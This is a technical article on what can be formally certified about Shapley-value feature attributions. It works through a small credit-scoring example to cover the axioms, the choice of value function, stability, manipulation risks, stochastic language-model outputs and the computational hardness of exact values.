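# Formal Guarantees for Shapley-Based Explanations

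## Shapley explanations and what could be certified about them

A Shapley-based explanation divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s to share a group's earnings among its members. Lenders, for example, use such explanations when they score loan applicants with a model too complicated to read. If somebody asks what an applicant's score is based on, the lender runs the explanation software and might answer that income mattered most. Justifying that answer takes more than one kind of proof.

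Lenders have legal reasons to care. In the United States, a creditor that turns down an applicant must disclose the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules in Regulation B, requires those reasons to accurately describe factors the creditor actually scored and forbids omitting a principal reason, but it prescribes no single method for finding them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment about the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerns a customer whom a phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. The Court held that such a person is entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the automated assessment, and that disclosing the algorithm alone is not enough.

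### From a model to a game

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features (recorded facts about the applicant, such as income or debt) and returns a number. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, without changing the model, usually by feeding it altered inputs and recording the outputs. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) see the main use for such explanations where a model that people can read directly is not feasible. They also warn that the explanations can be misleading, unstable or manipulable, which is a fair first list of what a certificate would have to rule out.

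Shapley's original problem was how to divide a group's earnings among its members, with no predictive model involved. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Any set S of employees is a coalition, and v(S) is the profit it earns. An employee's share is a weighted average, over all coalitions without that employee, of how much the profit rises when the employee joins.

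Shapley values are harder to define for features than for employees, because a company can earn some profit with half its staff, but a credit model has no output for half an application. As Chen and colleagues put it, a model is not a coalitional game until someone defines v(S) for it. This definition, called the value function, gives the model's score when only the features in coalition S are treated as known. Known features keep the applicant's values, and there are three common ways to choose values for the unknown ones.

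- The baseline value function sets the unknown features to those of one fixed reference input.
- The marginal value function, also called interventional, draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the resulting scores.
- The conditional value function, also called observational, draws the unknown features from the data given the known ones, and averages again.

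The sample of inputs that supplies the unknown features goes by the name of background data. With v in hand, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φ(i) = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out. The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The weights look arbitrary, but they have a simple source. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the equivalent reading: put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much the score moves when i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders, and w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

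Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to the application of Shapley values to model predictions. It is now also the name of the software library. They showed that, for a fixed v, only one additive division has a certain set of desirable properties. Their own v was the conditional one, but conditional averages are hard to compute, so they proposed approximating them with marginal ones by assuming that the features are independent. Papers still disagree about which version is standard. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, call the marginal value function standard, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional one standard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) treats the conditional, marginal and baseline versions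 as separate quantities with separate symbols, which is safer because "the SHAP value of income" does not identify a number until the value function is specified.

### A credit score worked through

Take a lender whose model reads three yes-or-no features: I (high income), D (low debt) and P (postcode in a certain area). The score is

f = 40I + 20D + 20ID

so high income is worth 40 points, low debt 20, and the two together another 20. The model ignores P. In the data I is 1 half the time, P always equals I, and D is an independent fair coin. The applicant has all three features equal to 1 and scores 80.

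Under the marginal value function, v(none) is the average score in the data when nothing is known about the applicant. Income contributes 20 points to this average, debt 10 and the combination 5 (a quarter of applicants have both high income and low debt), for a total of 35. If income is known to be high, the average is v(I) = 40 + 10 + 10 = 60. If debt is known to be low, it is v(D) = 20 + 20 + 10 = 50. If both are known, v(I,D) = 80. Adding P to any of these coalitions does not change its value.

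Income raises the score from 35 to 60 when it arrives before debt, a contribution of 25, and from 50 to 80 when it arrives after debt, a contribution of 30. Each case covers three of the six possible orders, because postcode's position doesn't matter, so income's Shapley value is 27.5. Debt contributes 15 if it comes before income and 20 if it comes after, so its value is 17.5. Postcode gets 0. The three values sum to 45, which is the applicant's score of 80 minus the average of 35. This adding-up property is called efficiency, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's terms.

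The order matters only because of the product term. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo derive how that term is divided in this type of model, with two features and an interaction. They compare a declined applicant with a single accepted one. Each feature gets its own effect, plus the interaction coefficient times its own change times the average level of the other feature. Replacing the accepted applicant with the population averages (one half for each feature) reproduces the numbers above: income gets 20 from its own term and 7.5 from the interaction, and debt gets 10 and 7.5.

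All of this concerns one applicant, so the values are local. An applicant with low income and high debt scores 0 and gets other values, and so do the two mixed cases:

| Applicant | Score | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 80 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 40 | 22.5 | −17.5 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 20 | −27.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Low income, high debt | 0 | −22.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
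| Mean absolute value | | 25 | 15 | 0 |

The last row gives the aggregate SHAP values, which are the averages of each feature's absolute SHAP values over the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, point out that SHAP began as a local method, but scientists now routinely use these averages to rank features for a whole model and discard the low-ranked ones. "Income mattered most" could therefore refer to this applicant (27.5 against 17.5) or to the lender's scoring in general (25 against 15). Both claims are true here, but they need different evidence, and it is unclear from the sentence which one the lender meant.

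### Five claims

Here, a certificate is a stated property of an explanation, together with the proof, assumptions and error probability that support it. One might want to state at least five such properties for the lender's sentence.

1. The division rule obeys stated axioms, efficiency being one.
2. The reported numbers are the true Shapley values, or lie within a stated distance of them.
3. The numbers are stable: they move little when someone redraws the data, retrains the model or slightly changes the input.
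4. Nobody can alter the explanation, or the model behind it, without the change coming to light.
5. The numbers support the conclusion that someone draws from them.

A proof of one is not partial evidence for the next, and the small credit model shows why.

The axioms are properties of the formula, but the number on the lender's screen is often an estimate, because the exact sum runs over exponentially many coalitions. Suppose the software samples only one order of the features. If income comes first, it reports 25 for income and 20 for debt. If debt comes first, it reports 30 and 15. None of these numbers is a Shapley value, but both pairs add up to 45, so they pass an auditor's easiest check, which is whether the values sum to the prediction minus the average. A certificate for the second claim has to cover each number individually. Boetius and colleagues give an algorithm for neural networks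 that computes proven lower and upper bounds on each exact value, and the bounds get tighter the longer it runs.

Even exact Shapley values can change with the background sample. The value of 27.5 for income depends on half the sample having high income. If the lender's sample happens to have 40 percent instead, with debt as before, the exact value of income for the same applicant and model is 33.

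Retraining can do worse. Since P always equals I in the data, a training run has no reason to prefer the original score to

g = 40P + 20D + 20PD

which gives every applicant in the data the same score. The exact marginal values for g are 27.5 for postcode, 17.5 for debt and 0 for income. Both sets of values are correct, each for its own model, and a proof of either is no help to a lender who retrains every quarter.

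Attributions can be unstable even when features are not perfect copies of each other, as real features rarely are. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.85. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income as the top driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. That example is illustrative, but they also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68 percent of them. They state explicitly that SHAP computes the right Shapley values for each model it gets, so the instability is not an error in SHAP.

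A stable explanation can still be dishonest, as when a lender reports the same invented numbers every time. A lender could also score people with g, which uses postcode, and publish the explanation of f, which uses income. Checking the predictions more carefully would not expose this, because f and g give real applicants the same scores. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves a general result of this form: a reliable and a compromised model can agree on accuracy, calibration and coverage (how often the model's stated ranges contain the truth) and still be distinguished by a certificate on the explanation.

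The marginal value function also makes it possible to manipulate Shapley values. To compute v(I), it combines the applicant's high income with postcodes drawn from the data, and half of those combinations have I = 1 and P = 0, which no real applicant has. Anyone who controls the model's output on these off-data inputs can partly control the Shapley values without changing any real applicant's score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a function that clearly depends on a feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the data.

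Even if the Shapley values are exact, stable and honestly reported, the lender cannot conclude from them that a low income would have lowered this applicant's score by 27.5 points. Changing I from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 80 to 20, a loss of 60 points. The 27.5 is income's average contribution over orders in which the other features may still be unknown, while the 60 is the effect of changing income alone with debt held fixed. This difference matters in practice because the Court of Justice suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, and a Shapley value does not contain that information.

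A large Shapley value for income does not imply that income is strong evidence about default. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) distinguishes a feature's contribution to the fitted score from what the feature adds to knowledge of default risk once the rest of the record is known. Heavy use of a credit line can contribute a lot to the score but add little to that knowledge if late payments already provide the same information.

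The five claims also need not be proved in order. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for a suitably shuffled dataset, a small aggregate value from the estimator KernelSHAP justifies dropping a feature, whether or not KernelSHAP comes close to the true Shapley values. This is an instance of the fifth claim that does not rely on the second.

### What each proof holds fixed

Each of these proofs is about a particular model, value function and data distribution. The pair f and g shows what happens when the model changes. The value function matters as much, since the baseline and conditional versions give different numbers for the same applicant. The background sample deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it can look like a technical setting. If the lender draws it only from customers with high income, v(none) is already 60, knowing the applicant's income adds nothing, and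 the values are 0 for income and 20 for debt. "Income mattered most" is then false, although the model, the applicant and the formula have not changed and the arithmetic is exact.

Lenders face this choice of reference point. The Bureau accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues list other options: the best values on every feature, the medians, or the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. Their method works with any of these, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

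Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference applicants affects the explanation. They simulated credit records and, for 400 declined applicants in each of five runs, computed exact baseline Shapley values for six groups of features, averaged over 50 reference applicants who had only just passed. They picked the 50 from that band either at random or by similarity to the declined applicant, as measured by the model's decision trees. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the declined applicants. By comparison, replacing the fitted model with the true risk function while keeping the same references changed it for 7 percent.

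One applicant, chosen as a pronounced case, had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. Against the random references, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in log-odds (the scale on which the model adds up risk), and revolving credit contributed −0.07. Against the similar references, who had delinquencies of their own but used less of their credit, revolving credit contributed the most, at 1.14, and delinquency contributed 0.61. Both sets of values account for the whole gap, so either could be certified as exact. Both reference groups consist of applicants who narrowly passed, so a certificate that described its comparison group only as "applicants near the passing score" would not establish which factor contributed most.

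## Choosing the value function and what the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other way of dividing a prediction among features has the same set of reasonable properties. This is a theorem about the coalition scores v(S), so it applies only after someone has chosen the value function, and a different choice can change which feature ranks first.

### Shapley's theorem

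Take any game v on a set N of players. Shapley's theorem uses four axioms for a rule that gives each player a share.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

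The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. In any single order of arrival, the contributions add up to v(N) − v(none), because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. Averaging over orders preserves this total, so the Shapley value satisfies efficiency.

The standard proof of uniqueness, which appears in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), uses unanimity games. The unanimity game for a coalition R has value 1 if every player in R is present and 0 otherwise. The axioms require that players outside R get 0, because they add nothing, and that players in R split the 1 equally, because they are interchangeable. Once v(none) is subtracted, every game is a unique weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines every player's share.

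The credit model f = 40I + 20D + 20ID illustrates the proof. With the baseline value function and a reference applicant who has 0 on every feature, the game is 40 times the unanimity game for income, plus 20 times the one for debt, plus 20 times the one for the pair. Income gets 40 + 10 = 50, debt gets 20 + 10 = 30, and postcode gets 0. Any rule that obeys all four axioms must divide the 80 points this way.

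### Young's theorem

Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend, because it is unclear what adding two games means for a credit applicant. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection and cites a game theory textbook that calls the axiom mathematically convenient but less innocent than the others.

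In 1985, H. Peyton Young replaced linearity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, that player's share in the first game is at least as large. He showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

The proof starts with two games in which a player adds the same amounts. Monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's shares are equal. A player's share therefore depends only on that player's own contributions. In the game above, income adds nothing to the debt-only term, so deleting that term doesn't change income's share. This leaves 40 for income alone and 20 for the pair, 60 in total. Debt's share of this smaller game depends only on the pair term, which symmetry splits equally, so debt gets 10. Postcode gets 0,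 so efficiency gives income the remaining 50.

The general proof repeats this step by induction on the number of terms. A player who is missing from some term gets the same share as in a shorter sum, where the answer is already known. Players who belong to every term are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

So rejecting linearity is not enough to reject the Shapley value. A critic also has to reject monotonicity, which is easier to motivate.

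### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee based their theorem about model explanations on Young's theorem. They represent an input as a list of ones and zeros showing which features are present, and assume a fixed rule for converting any such list back into an input the model can score. They then require explanations to have three properties.

Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom. Consistency is strong monotonicity applied to two models instead of two games. If a feature's contribution to every coalition stays the same or grows when the model changes, its value must not fall. Missingness gives 0 to any feature that is absent from the original input, whereas the null player axiom covers features that the model ignores. If an applicant's income, debt and postcode are all on file, missingness imposes no condition.

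Symmetry is not on this list. Lundberg and Lee claimed that it follows from consistency and concluded that only Shapley values have the three properties. They also inferred that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency.

Both conclusions are false as stated. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample with two features. The score is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Consider a rule that always adds feature 2 first and then feature 1, crediting each with the resulting increase in score. Feature 2 gets 1 and feature 1 gets 2, which add up to 3, so local accuracy holds. Consistency holds too, because each feature's credit is one of its contributions, which grows if they all grow. But the two features are interchangeable,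 so the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

van Batenburg traces the error to a step in which Lundberg and Lee swap two features and expect the result to follow, which it does only if symmetry already holds. Sundararajan and Najmi had published a similar counterexample years earlier, in an appendix, using a product of three features and one fixed order. The claim has survived both. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, a study of models that answer questions about videos, still attribute the three-property version to Lundberg and Lee without a correction.

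Adding symmetry back contradicts the other properties if it covers absent features as well as present ones. Suppose feature 2 is absent, but would have contributed exactly as much as feature 1. Missingness sets feature 2's value to zero, symmetry then sets feature 1's value to zero, and local accuracy fails. The formula printed in the original theorem also has the wrong weights. In van Batenburg's three-feature example with one feature absent, the values add up to 1 instead of 2.

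His repaired theorem restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present. Together with local accuracy and missingness, these restricted axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value. The proof turns the model into a game on the present features, shows that an explanation satisfying restricted consistency can depend only on that game, and applies Young's theorem.

The proof assumes that v(S) is the model's score on a single input, and that this input is different for each coalition. The baseline value function satisfies this whenever the applicant differs from the reference on every feature. The marginal and conditional versions do not, because they average over many inputs. We can still apply Young's theorem directly to v in those cases, but the result is then about rules that divide every possible game, including games that no model would produce.

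A certificate that a program reports Shapley values cannot cite Lundberg and Lee's three properties alone, because a program that always used the same single order of the credit features would satisfy all three without reporting Shapley values. The values that SHAP software is meant to compute stay the same, since Shapley values do satisfy symmetry.

### What consistency certifies

The consistency guarantee compares two models at one input under one value function. It does not ensure that explanations agree with each other, as the name might suggest.

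Suppose the lender retrains the model and gets 50I + 20D + 20ID. Against the all-zeros reference, income now contributes 50 points when added before debt and 70 when added after, up from 40 and 60. Consistency guarantees that its Shapley value does not fall, and here it rises from 50 to 60.

If some of a feature's contributions rise and others fall, the axiom doesn't apply, and the feature's value can rise or fall. Under 30I + 20D + 35ID, income contributes 30 when added before debt and 65 when added after it. Its value drops to 47.5, even though changing this applicant's income from high to low would now lower the output by 65 points instead of 60.

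Model g is equivalent to f but uses postcode instead of income. Income's marginal value is 27.5 under f and 0 under g, and both explanations satisfy the consistency axiom. The axiom only requires income's value to be no lower under f than under g, so it doesn't guarantee a lender similar explanations for equally good models. It also doesn't constrain how explanations compare between applicants, or between KernelSHAP and another method.

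The guarantee also applies to v in cases where a reader might not expect it. The lender's model never uses postcodes, but with the conditional value function, knowing that the postcode is 1 reveals that income is high. If the model puts 10 more points on income, postcode's contributions to some coalitions grow and none shrink, so under consistency, its Shapley value cannot fall. It rises from 13.3 to 15.8.

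### Three answers for one applicant

Here are the exact Shapley values for the applicant with high income, low debt and postcode 1, under each of the three value functions.

| Value function | Points to divide | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all-zeros reference | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Marginal | 45 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 45 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 13.3 |

For the conditional row, income and postcode carry the same information, so whichever comes second adds nothing. Income contributes 25 points in the two orders where it comes first, 30 in the one order where it comes after debt but before postcode, and 0 in the other three. Its average is 13.3, and so is postcode's. Debt contributes 15 when it comes first and 20 otherwise, which averages to 18.3.

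All three rows obey every axiom so far, even though the conditional row ranks debt first and credits a feature that the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a smaller case in which the model returns its first feature and the second is a copy of it. The conditional version splits the credit equally between them. The paper explains that this doesn't violate the null player axiom because the axiom is about v, and the copy is not a null player in v. Knowing the copy's value changes the average output, even though the model ignores it.

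Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible choices of v make the uniqueness result meaningless for model explanation. That is a bit strong, since the theorem still excludes every other way of dividing a given v. But their examples show that the problem also affects models trained on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version, computed from the training data, gave nonzero values to the other seven. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, and the conditional version gives all ten features the same value whatever the model does.

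They also report that the conditional version violates linearity, but this is because they change the set of players between games. They explain each component model using only the features it reads, and the sum using the features of both. With the same players throughout, linearity holds in their example, because the conditional average of a sum of models is the sum of their conditional averages.

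### Explaining the model or the data

The case for the marginal value function is causal. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Real income may influence where somebody lives, but one can change the algorithm's income input without changing its postcode input. The marginal average measures how the output responds to that intervention, and computing it requires no theory of how income and postcode influence each other. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined the value function as the quantity their practical shortcut computes. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the marginal version now dominates in recent research and in the most widely used software.

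The interventional value function requires the model to score inputs that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from the data almost always breaks this relation. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its outputs on them enter the explanation. Janzing's argument justifies asking what the algorithm would do on these inputs, but it does not make the answer relevant to a real applicant.

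Conditional values avoid impossible inputs and can expose proxies. If a lender removes a protected attribute from its model but keeps features that predict it, the conditional version can still credit that attribute. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because the conditional version also has serious problems. Calculating it exactly requires a separate conditional distribution for every coalition, and someone has to decide which features count as players.

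The credit model has the same structure as one of their examples. Without postcode, the conditional game gives income 27.5 and debt 17.5, as in the marginal version. Adding postcode lowers income to 13.3, below debt. Income and postcode together then get 26.7, so the game does not simply split income's original 27.5 between the two copies. With ten interchangeable copies of income, each would get about 2.5. Two auditors of the same lender could therefore report different leading factors because one included more columns.

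One remedy is to give up symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and co-authors to average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If income determines postcode, three of the six orders remain, and the conditional values become 26.7 for income, 18.3 for debt and 0 for postcode. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead changes v, replacing the conditional average with the effect of an intervention on the real features. Both remedies need causal knowledge that a lender may not have, and an auditor would have to check that knowledge as well as the arithmetic.

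*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) replies directly to Kumar and co-authors. It argues that the disagreement is not a flaw in Shapley values, because the marginal and conditional versions answer different questions. It recommends the marginal version for understanding how a particular model works and the conditional version for learning about the world through the model.

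They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average. Predicted default risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was almost certain to favor that ranking. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting the feature to the average changes the score.

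The second experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took gene expression data from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. However, they point out that marginal values can also spread credit among correlated genes if the fitted model is an elastic net, which keeps such genes together. So conditional values are not the only option, even when the question is about the world.

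Their distinction resolves the lender's case fairly well. A conditional explanation that lists postcode would be hard to reconcile with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on reasons, even if its values were exact, but it could be useful to a regulator investigating whether income is a proxy for neighbourhood.

### Axioms for the model itself

Another response is to state the axioms for f instead of v, as Sundararajan and Najmi do for the baseline value function. Their null player axiom gives an attribution of 0 to any feature that the model does not use. They also require that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution. And if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature for the person in question must not lower its attribution. Only the baseline version satisfies these axioms together with linearity,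 symmetry and some technical conditions. *Shapley in Context* (2026) extends this line of work to language models that process financial text, and proves that baseline Shapley values preserve a set of monotonicity properties taken from finance.

This result is stronger for an auditor, who can check its conditions against the model without first accepting a particular v. It still depends on the list of axioms. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input, satisfies a slightly different list, and each method has its own uniqueness theorem. For a model that returns (x + y)³, with a reference of 0 for both features and an input of x = 5 and y = 1, the baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs. Both pairs add up to 216.

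The reference is also a choice, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider an advantage. For instance, a lender can set the reference's age to the applicant's own, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. This makes the explanation more useful to the applicant, but an auditor might notice that it also guarantees a value of 0 for age.

Model-level axioms can also conflict with reasonable intuitions. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and an applicant has 2 on both. If 90 percent of people have a 2 on the first feature and 10 percent have a 2 on the second, the applicant's marginal Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features identically. Janzing and colleagues disagree because the question is why this applicant differs from the average, and the rarer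 value accounts for more of the difference. Their answer seems right for that question, and the example also shows that an axiom cannot be judged without a stated question.

Kumar and colleagues have a further objection that applies to every value function. If a model multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero, its average output is 0 unless all the features are known, so the Shapley value divides the prediction equally among them. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This split is defensible because every factor is needed to get any output, but it doesn't help in deciding which input to change. They also describe a one-feature model, 2 − (x − 1)², for somebody with x = 1. The feature gets a positive value of 2, which might suggest that a higher x would be better, but any change in x lowers the score.

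The equal split and the value of 2 are both correct Shapley values. Kumar and co-authors object to the inference that an attribution is a good explanation because it satisfies the axioms. Neither Shapley's nor Young's proof supports that inference.

### When the score itself is random

So far, each v(S) has been a fixed number. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same part of a prompt can produce a different score each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold in this case. The players are pieces of a prompt, such as a patient's symptoms. The method runs the model on each subset of these pieces and scores its answer by its similarity to the answer for the full prompt.

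Efficiency fails if the software makes a fresh draw every time it needs a score. Suppose a prompt has two pieces, A and B. The score is always 0 with neither, 5 with B alone and 10 with both, but A alone gives 4 or 6 at random. The software uses the score for A alone twice, adding it when it computes A's value and subtracting it when it computes B's. In Shapley's proof these two terms cancel, but if the software draws 6 the first time and 4 the second, they don't. Both pieces then get 5.5, and the total is 11 instead of 10.

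Symmetry and the null player axiom hold only conditionally, as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge. A piece has a value of 0 if adding it never changes the observed scores. With random outputs, this will rarely happen, even for a piece that has no influence on the model.

Caching fixes this formally. The software draws one score per coalition, stores it and reuses it, so the game is an ordinary one and efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom all hold. But in the example, a stored score of 6 gives A 5.5 and B 4.5, while a stored score of 4 gives the reverse. Both results satisfy the axioms, yet they rank the pieces differently. An irrelevant phrase can also still get credit, because the software stores separate draws for "A" and "A with the phrase". Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

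The tests of these variants used GPT-4.1 mini with prompts listing up to ten symptoms. As the number of symptoms changed, cached values stayed closer to the fresh-draw values than did the shortcuts that require less computation. The comparison treated the fresh-draw values as the gold standard, although they are the ones without an efficiency guarantee, so it provides little evidence about which variant is more accurate.

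The alternative is to target each coalition's average score. This average is a fixed number, so all four axioms apply to it, and a phrase with no influence gets exactly 0. Linearity, which Naudot and colleagues set aside because they never combine games, implies that the average of the Shapley values over many random games equals the Shapley value of the average game. In the example, that value is 5 for each piece. With a finite number of fresh draws, the reported values only approximate it, and Naudot and colleagues note that repeated sampling does not restore exact efficiency.

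Other work keeps the randomness in the result. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses games in which each v(S) is a random variable, so the Shapley values are random variables too. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) derives formulas for the mean and variance of the Shapley value when the players' data are random. For some tasks, it is possible to avoid sampling an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Pollard and Wray use the model's internal scores for the possible answers instead of only the answer it gives.

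A certificate for a language model must therefore specify which game it covers. *MeClear* (2026), which divides credit among the stored memories of a language-model agent, fixes one set of observed scores and analyses the error from trying only some of the orders. Efficiency holds for that fixed game, but the error analysis does not cover how much the values would change if another run of the agent produced different scores.

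## Computing exact values or proven bounds

To certify that reported numbers are the true Shapley values, one must compute those values exactly or find an interval that provably contains them. The direct way to compute them is to score every coalition, but the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. The credit model has three features and so 2³ = 8 coalitions, while a model with 30 features has more than a billion. For each coalition, the marginal value function needs one model run per background row.

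Whether Shapley values can be computed quickly depends on both the model and the value function. Exact marginal values are quick to compute for linear models and many tree models. For neural networks, no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, but an algorithm published in 2026 often finishes on small ones.

### What the hardness results rule out

Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. #P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of counting problems in which each solution can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also prove P =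 NP, because counting the solutions to a problem shows whether any exist.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) starts with independent features, for which the marginal and conditional versions agree. It proves that computing a model's Shapley values is then as hard as computing its average output, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the values add up to the prediction minus the average output. Subtracting their sum from the prediction therefore gives the average.

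The other direction is to recover Shapley values from averages alone. Take the credit model without postcode and fix income at 1, which leaves a score of 40 + 40D. Let a be the average score when debt is unknown, and b the score when debt is known to be low. Suppose a program can compute only average scores, but can do so for any share of low-debt applicants. The average is 70 for a share of 75 percent and 75 for a share of 87.5 percent. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove an identity that makes twice the first average equal to a + b and four times the second equal to a + 3b. So a + b = 140 and a + 3b = 300, which gives a = 60 and b = 80.

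With income fixed at 0, the same procedure gives 10 and 20. Half of all applicants have high income, so learning that this one does raises the expected score by half the difference, which is 25 points if debt is unknown and 30 if it is known. The average is 27.5, as before. This method takes longer than direct calculation when there are only two features. But with n features, each unknown is a total over all coalitions of one size, so we solve for about n unknowns instead of scoring 2ⁿ coalitions.

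Linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees have averages that are easy to compute, so their Shapley values are also easy to compute when the features are independent. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* credits Arenas and co-authors with a similar result for a family of logical circuits. Computing Shapley values for logistic regression is #P-hard if the model's output is a probability, even when all combinations of feature values are equally likely. The same is true for neural networks with sigmoid activations, since each unit is a logistic regression. A lender with a logistic scorecard can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds, which are a linear function of the features.

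Real features are rarely independent. For the conditional value function on observed data, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is #P-hard even for a model that returns one of its features, so using a simpler model doesn't help. The average output takes only one pass through the data, but the coalitions make the problem hard. Each coalition selects the rows that match the applicant on the coalition's features, and summing over all these selections is equivalent to counting the solutions of a formula with one clause for every entry in which a row differs from the applicant.

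*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* shows that computing baseline Shapley values is hard for sigmoid networks, even though each coalition needs only one model run. The proof uses weighted voting. Suppose three shareholders have 4, 4 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 8. The third shareholder is powerless, because their votes can never change the result. With many shareholders, finding out whether one of them is powerless is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. A sigmoid network can simulate such a vote, with features as shareholders, and a powerful shareholder's feature then has a Shapley value above a known threshold. A polynomial-time method for computing baseline values would therefore also identify powerless shareholders in polynomial time.

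If a tree ensemble adds its trees' outputs, linearity allows software to explain each tree separately and add the results. This doesn't work if the trees decide by majority vote. For each clause of a logical formula, the proof that this case is computationally hard builds a tree that votes yes only if the clause holds and an extra feature is switched on. It then adds trees that always vote no, enough that the ensemble outputs yes only when every clause holds. The extra feature has a positive baseline Shapley value exactly when the formula has a solution.

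The table combines the results of both papers. "Hard" means that a polynomial-time method for the whole class would prove P = NP.

| Model | Polynomial time | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Baseline; marginal; conditional if features are independent | Conditional on observed data |
| Single tree, or trees whose outputs are added | Baseline; marginal; conditional if features are independent | Conditional on observed data |
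| Trees that decide by majority vote | None of the three | All three |
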